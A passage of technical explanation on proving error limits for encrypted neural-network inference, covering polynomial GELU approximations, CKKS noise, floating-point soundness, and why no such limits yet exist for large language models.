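The GELU limits are small enough to settle nearly any credit-risk or digit decision, but too large to settle any decision by the larger CIFAR-10 network. That network's scores span only 35 points, so no two can differ by the required 37.3. The actual errors are usually much smaller than the limit, since the network still classifies about 75% of pictures correctly, but the client can't prove the error is small for any particular picture.

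A complete limit would also have to cover the CKKS noise. This noise was at most about 0.0001 in these tests, but that was measured on sample inputs and isn't guaranteed for others. Deeper networks need bootstrapping, which adds more noise and isn't yet included in the method. Kern and colleagues expect their limits to become loose for deeper networks, such as modern image classifiers.

The original model also rounds its calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a limit calculated for exact arithmetic need not hold for the floating-point network that people actually run. The owner has to specify the original model's number format and order of operations before anyone can say how far the encrypted answer is from the original one. If the check allows a tolerance, ε also has to include the most that a dishonest server could shift the answer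 by exploiting that tolerance.

Nobody has a useful limit of this kind for a whole language model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to carry guaranteed ranges through attention and other layers of unencrypted models and found that they often became too wide to support any conclusion. *Seal, Then Sample*, which checks models of up to 70 billion weights, allows a range of values in its normalisation steps, where the model rescales its numbers. It is not known whether every value in that range leads to the same tokens. A single different token can change the rest of a reply, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

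Without a proven limit, the owner can commit to the polynomial network, with its fixed ranges, as the promised model. The client then tests the encrypted service itself, so polynomial errors, overflows and noise all show up as wrong answers. This gives an error rate for typical inputs, not a guarantee for each prediction, and the test data must resemble what the client will send later. A test on MNIST digits alone would have missed the 5% of USPS digits that fell outside the range.
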